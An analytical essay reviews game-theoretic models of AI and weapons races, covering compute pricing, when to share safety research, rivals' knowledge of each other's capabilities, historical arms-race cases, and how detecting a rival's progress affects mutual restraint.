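A government could also influence safety through the price of computing power. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models developers who buy computing power and divide it between safety and performance. Cheaper computing power makes both easier to produce, so its effect on risk depends on whether safety or performance grows faster.

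In the model, the odds that a developer avoids causing a disaster are proportional to safety compute raised to the power a, divided by performance raised to the power t. Performance is proportional to the compute used for it, raised to the power b. Doubling both amounts of compute multiplies the odds of safety by 2^(a − tb). If a and b are both 0.5, the odds fall by about 16% when t is 1.5 and rise by about 19% when t is 0.5. Between identical developers, more expensive compute therefore improves safety only if t is greater than a/b, that is, if systems become much harder to make safe as they become more capable.

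A large enough subsidy to one developer can make the risk of disaster as low as desired, because the recipient then has the resources to both win and be careful. With smaller subsidies, Jensen and colleagues usually favour subsidising the more productive developer when the tradeoff between safety and performance is steep, since helping the weaker one makes the race closer and leads to more corner-cutting. Backing a developer that is only slightly more concerned about safety than its rivals often increases the risk. These results come from solving the model numerically.

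### When to share safety research

Based on Proposition 1, Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers should sometimes hold back the results of safety research on powerful weapons until the research has progressed far enough to reduce the risk substantially. Their example is fully autonomous weapons, which major militaries have refrained from fielding partly for fear of horrific mistakes. A modest improvement in reliability might persuade governments to deploy them while substantial risks remain. They also suggest that governments consider this danger before sharing safety insights with each other.

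The advice is hard to follow because a researcher would have to know how close rivals are to switching to a riskier version, which depends on their enmity. If δ0 is 30%, holding back an insight that would cut it to 16% keeps the risk at 8.7% between the milder rivals in the table, but leaves it at 31.5% instead of 16.8% between the bitter ones. Timing also matters because, as *Notes on risk compensation* points out, safety work can't encourage a lab to take more risk if the lab has already decided how capable a system to deploy.

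A second suggestion is to make a less powerful version safer, so that states choose it over a more capable but riskier one. This can work well in the model. At an enmity of 0.3 and a δ0 of 16%, cutting δ1 from 5% to 1% makes partial implementation an equilibrium again and reduces the overall risk from 16.8% to about 1.7%. But it can backfire in the same way. If δ0 is 22% and δ1 is 8%, both players can wait and run no risk. Cutting δ1 to 5% makes partial implementation tempting, and the risk rises to 8.7%.

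Writers on AI safety have given related advice for other reasons. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) recommends safety research that doesn't also advance general capabilities, because those advances can bring dangerous systems sooner. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) recommends improving the performance of safe designs, so that developers give up less performance by choosing them. Some designs, such as models that reason step by step in text, perform better and are also easier to oversee.

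Regulation could reduce the need to withhold anything if it stops developers from turning safety gains into extra risk, but its design matters. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a general-purpose system that one company builds and specialists adapt. Weak safety standards imposed only on the specialists can reduce safety, while adequate standards for both can improve safety and performance together. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) compares limits on danger with fixed development dates. More productive safety research shortens the delay needed to stay under a risk ceiling, such as a 1% chance of catastrophe per company per month, and lowers the risk when dates are fixed.

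## What rivals know about each other's capabilities

In Stafford and colleagues' model, players can see each other's knowledge levels, so each always knows whether it is ahead or behind. Real weapons programmes are usually secret, and the paper's results don't cover rivals who have to guess how much the other knows.

Stafford and colleagues also consider a world in which great powers can no longer keep secrets because cyberattacks have outpaced cyberdefence. They expect two bitter enemies to take fewer risks if this openness brings them to the same level than if one were behind. But openness could also turn a state with no hope of catching up into a capable competitor, which might raise the risk dramatically. A state with a temporary advantage would also have a reason to take more risks while it lasted. These are conjectures that they leave for later work.

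Stafford's findings are mostly about states learning to build what their rivals can build, rather than learning how advanced those rivals are, which the players in the model already know. A spy who steals a rival's design makes the laggard more capable, but counting the rival's prototypes would only change the laggard's beliefs about how advanced the rival is.

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, by Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager, cites the 2021 version of Stafford's paper for the claim that a state which overestimates its rival may invest too much in capability and increase the risk. The article later lists the 2021 model among those that assume everyone knows everyone's capability. The two statements are hard to reconcile, because players can't overestimate a capability they know. The 2021 version may have included an extension or an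 informal remark on the subject. The 2022 model can't produce such a result, so it is unclear whether the finding is Stafford's.

The idea itself is plausible. In 1947, Newsweek quoted Albert Einstein as saying that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb if he had known Germany would fail to build one.

### A model of rivals who have to guess

Emery-Xu and colleagues build on a model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, in which performance is capability minus safety and the winner's safety level is its chance of avoiding disaster. Each of two states has a random capability between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely. A state receives 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if its rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e is enmity. When μ is large, differences in capability tend to outweigh any performance a state can gain by cutting safety.

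In the older model the best performer always wins. Here it only has better odds, which depend on the *decisiveness* of the race, m. A state with a performance lead of L wins with probability

1/(1 + exp(−mL)).

If decisiveness (m) is 0, each state has a 50% chance of winning, whatever its lead. With a lead of 0.1, a state wins about 52% of the time when m is 1, 65% when m is 6 and 95% when m is 30. As m grows without limit, the model approaches the older one. The paper predicts that decisiveness will be low early in a field's development, when nobody knows which efforts will succeed, and high when a technology is nearly finished or improves on an existing one.

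They compare three conditions:

- Neither state knows any capability, including its own.
- Each state knows only its own capability (private knowledge).
- Both states know both capabilities (public knowledge).

A state might not know even its own capability. Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that AI developers were close to this situation, because they knew their resources but not how hard AI was to build or which approach would work.

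Emery-Xu and colleagues prove that complete ignorance is never riskier than private knowledge. Public knowledge is safer than private knowledge when decisiveness is lower, but can be riskier when it is high. In the case they plot, with μ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, public knowledge becomes riskier above a decisiveness of about 6. More decisive races are also more dangerous for most parameter values, because a small sacrifice of safety then raises the chance of winning by more.

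### Why knowing can help or hurt

Public knowledge is most dangerous when it reveals a close race. Suppose two states learn that they are exactly tied and both choose a safety level of s. If one of them cuts its safety by a small amount, ε, it loses ε/2, because it wins half the time and is now slightly less safe when it does. Its chance of winning rises by mε/4, and winning instead of losing is worth es. The cost and the benefit balance when

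s = 2/(em),

up to a maximum of 1. At an enmity of 0.9, tied states are perfectly safe if m is 2. If m is 6, their safety level is 0.37 and the risk of disaster is 63%. If m is 20, the risk is 89%.

If one state instead learns that it leads by 1 in capability, and m is 6, the leader is perfectly safe under the model's equations. The laggard picks a safety level of about 0.3 but wins 15% of the time, so the risk is about 10%. All of that risk comes from the laggard winning with low safety, which can't happen in the older model.

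When capabilities are private knowledge, a state can't tell whether the race is close. A strong state assumes it is probably ahead, so it is careful, while a weak one assumes it is behind and takes risks. When the best performer always wins, a weak state wins only if its rival is weak too. As μ rises, the chance that both are weak falls in proportion to 1/μ², but the chance that they are close falls only in proportion to 1/μ. Close races therefore become the bigger danger, which makes public knowledge riskier than private knowledge.

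As decisiveness falls, luck plays a larger part in who wins. Two states that know they are close in capability soon find that cutting safety does little to improve their chances, so they become much more careful. States with private knowledge respond more slowly, because the winner and loser are usually further apart in capability and a little more luck barely changes their odds. Reckless weak states also win more often. If decisiveness falls far enough, private knowledge can become riskier than public knowledge.

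A state that knows nothing about relative capabilities gives itself an even chance of winning. It never learns that it is weak, so it has no special reason to gamble, and it never learns that a rival is close.

### How general is the information hazard?

Armstrong and colleagues had already called knowledge of capabilities an "information hazard", meaning true information that can leave people worse off. The table shows the risk of disaster, calculated from their formulas, when there are two competitors and the best performer always wins.

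| Enmity | μ | No knowledge | Private knowledge | Public knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 3 | 0% | 8% | 16% |
| 0.9 | 1 | 44% | 65% | 63% |
| 0.9 | 1.44 | 20% | 49% | 49% |
| 0.9 | 3 | 0% | 13% | 27% |

Ignorance is safest in every row, but public knowledge is sometimes safer than private knowledge. The abstract's claim that danger increases the more teams know about each other is therefore too strong. The body of the report includes the exception, which occurs when enmity and μ are both low.

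The fourth row also shows why a decisiveness of 6 isn't a general threshold. It uses the values that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, and as decisiveness grows without limit, the risks under private and public knowledge become almost identical. By their printed condition, public knowledge is riskier in that limit only if μ is above about 2.8 at this enmity, which isn't true of the plotted case. The older formulas put the dividing line at about 1.44. Under either version, a different μ could move the switch or remove it.

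In their main model, only the winner can cause a disaster. In an extension, the loser's safety level also affects the risk, as when both states run dangerous tests. Each state then benefits less from its own caution, and the risk rises in all three conditions. With the plotted values, no knowledge and unlimited decisiveness, giving both states' safety equal weight raises the risk from 20% to 56%. This extension is closer to Stafford's model, in which a losing player can also cause a disaster.

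### The missile gap, Sputnik and South Africa's bomb

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their model with four historical cases, one for each combination of a small or large gap and private or public knowledge.

Stafford and his coauthors use the missile race of the late 1950s as an example of a race with a large gap between rivals, each of which knows only its own capabilities. In 1957, Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". The US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead and could have hundreds of intercontinental missiles by 1959. According to the paper, the United States thought it was behind and built up dangerously fast. In 1961 it learned that the Soviets had only four such missiles, while it had 40.

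This case doesn't fit the model well. The United States was ahead but overestimated its rival. In the model, a state with private knowledge knows its own capability and has accurate beliefs about the range of capabilities its rival might have, so neither state systematically misjudges the other. The timing doesn't fit well either. Most of the build-up, from 40 missiles to more than 1,000 by 1965, came after the United States had learned it was ahead, when the model implies that a clear leader could relax. The number of missiles a state builds also doesn't measure how safely it develops them.

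Sputnik, their example of a small gap with public knowledge, fits the model better. Each superpower knew that the other had a satellite programme, but the United States underestimated Soviet progress and President Eisenhower gave speed a low priority. After the Soviet launch in October 1957, he revived a delayed project. An American satellite test failed that December, and another succeeded in January 1958. The launch revealed that the race was close, and the laggard sped up, as the model predicts. But the evidence is mainly about speed, and the article doesn't show how much safety the United States gave up.

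South Africa is the example of a small gap with private knowledge. It built its first nuclear weapon in secret in 1979 and five more by 1990, and its rivals did not respond with weapons programmes of their own. Secrecy may well have prevented a race. However, the model is about how carefully states behave once they are racing, and the authors acknowledge that it takes entry into the race as given. Their fourth case, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, has the same problem. Most countries that are far behind stay out of the nuclear race, but they also receive civilian technology in return and risk retaliation if they enter.

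The cases show that states react to what they believe about their rivals. They don't establish whether the model is right, because only one case was chosen for each combination, and the cases also differ in enmity, technology and decisiveness. A real test would require classifying many races by what the rivals knew before looking at how much safety each side gave up.

### Hidden progress and mutual restraint

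Information affects whether rivals can hold each other to restraint, as well as how states behave when they can't make a deal. In January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. Fudenberg and Koh quote both men in *Racing to Ruin*, which studies how much restraint depends on seeing what a rival does.

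In the two-firm model, if each firm sees immediately when the other stops for good, neither goes beyond the level at which it would stop if its rival were not advancing. A firm that stops at that level knows its rival will see this and stop too. If firms are slow to detect a stop, the first to stop falls behind, and its rival's progress keeps exposing it to disaster. When detection is slow enough, there is an equilibrium in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain.

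Faster detection doesn't always help. Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that suspect their rival is a type that never stops. When trust is low, rational firms race until disaster strikes. With intermediate trust, they may either stop immediately or race forever. In that case, a firm with faster detection loses less by waiting for proof that its rival has stopped. This can at first eliminate the equilibrium in which both stop early, though even faster detection restores it.

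In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh examine the gap between the models firms deploy and the more advanced ones they keep internally. A firm's new capability becomes visible, profitable and dangerous only after a fixed lag. A firm that secretly abandons pacing can therefore race for that long before its rival notices, and by then it has a lasting lead.

The effect can be calculated from the earlier profit rates, assuming that safety research advances at half the firms' top speed and that the disaster rate is constant whenever deployed capabilities are ahead of safety research. If the disaster rate is below 0.5, the firms cannot keep pacing, however short the lag. At 0.7, they can do so only if the lag is no longer than about 0.2 of the model's units of time, and at 0.9, the limit rises to about 0.6. At 1 or above, they can keep pacing with any lag. Fudenberg and Koh suggest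 that firms could benefit from committing to reveal internal progress, for example through outside evaluators who work inside the company.

Gan considers a much more radical openness, in which every lab immediately publishes all its capability findings. Nobody can get ahead, and each lab fully shares the danger its research adds to, so the labs slow to the pace they would have chosen together. In the baseline, this cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 6%. It is the extreme case of the hopeful side of Stafford's conjecture, because instant publication leaves no laggards. In practice, publication takes time, labs keep some research private, and foreign rivals can read what is published. In Stafford's model, a partial leak could still produce a capable laggard.

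Public knowledge of capabilities may also make some agreements easier. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* extends the older model with a pledge that the winner will give part of its profits to good causes. If the winner gives away half, and firms consider such a donation 40% as bad as a disaster, an enmity of 0.9 has the same effect on safety as one of about 0.56. A leader with a capability lead of 0.45 would then choose a safety level of 0.8 instead of 0.5. Firms would often accept a wider range of pledges once they know each other's capabilities, and those that have already signed rarely want to withdraw when they learn them.

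Fudenberg and Koh note that in September 2026 Amodei called for slowing the development of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions could catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI and other leaders of American AI firms soon publicly supported him. Such rivals could check on each other if they published figures on their models' capabilities.

In the model of Emery-Xu and colleagues, such figures could make the race less intense if they showed a large gap, or more intense if they showed a small one and a slight lead was likely to be decisive. The kind of pacing that Fudenberg and Koh describe would require figures on internal models as well as released ones. The figures would also have to be hard to game, because otherwise a lab could race ahead while appearing to hold back.
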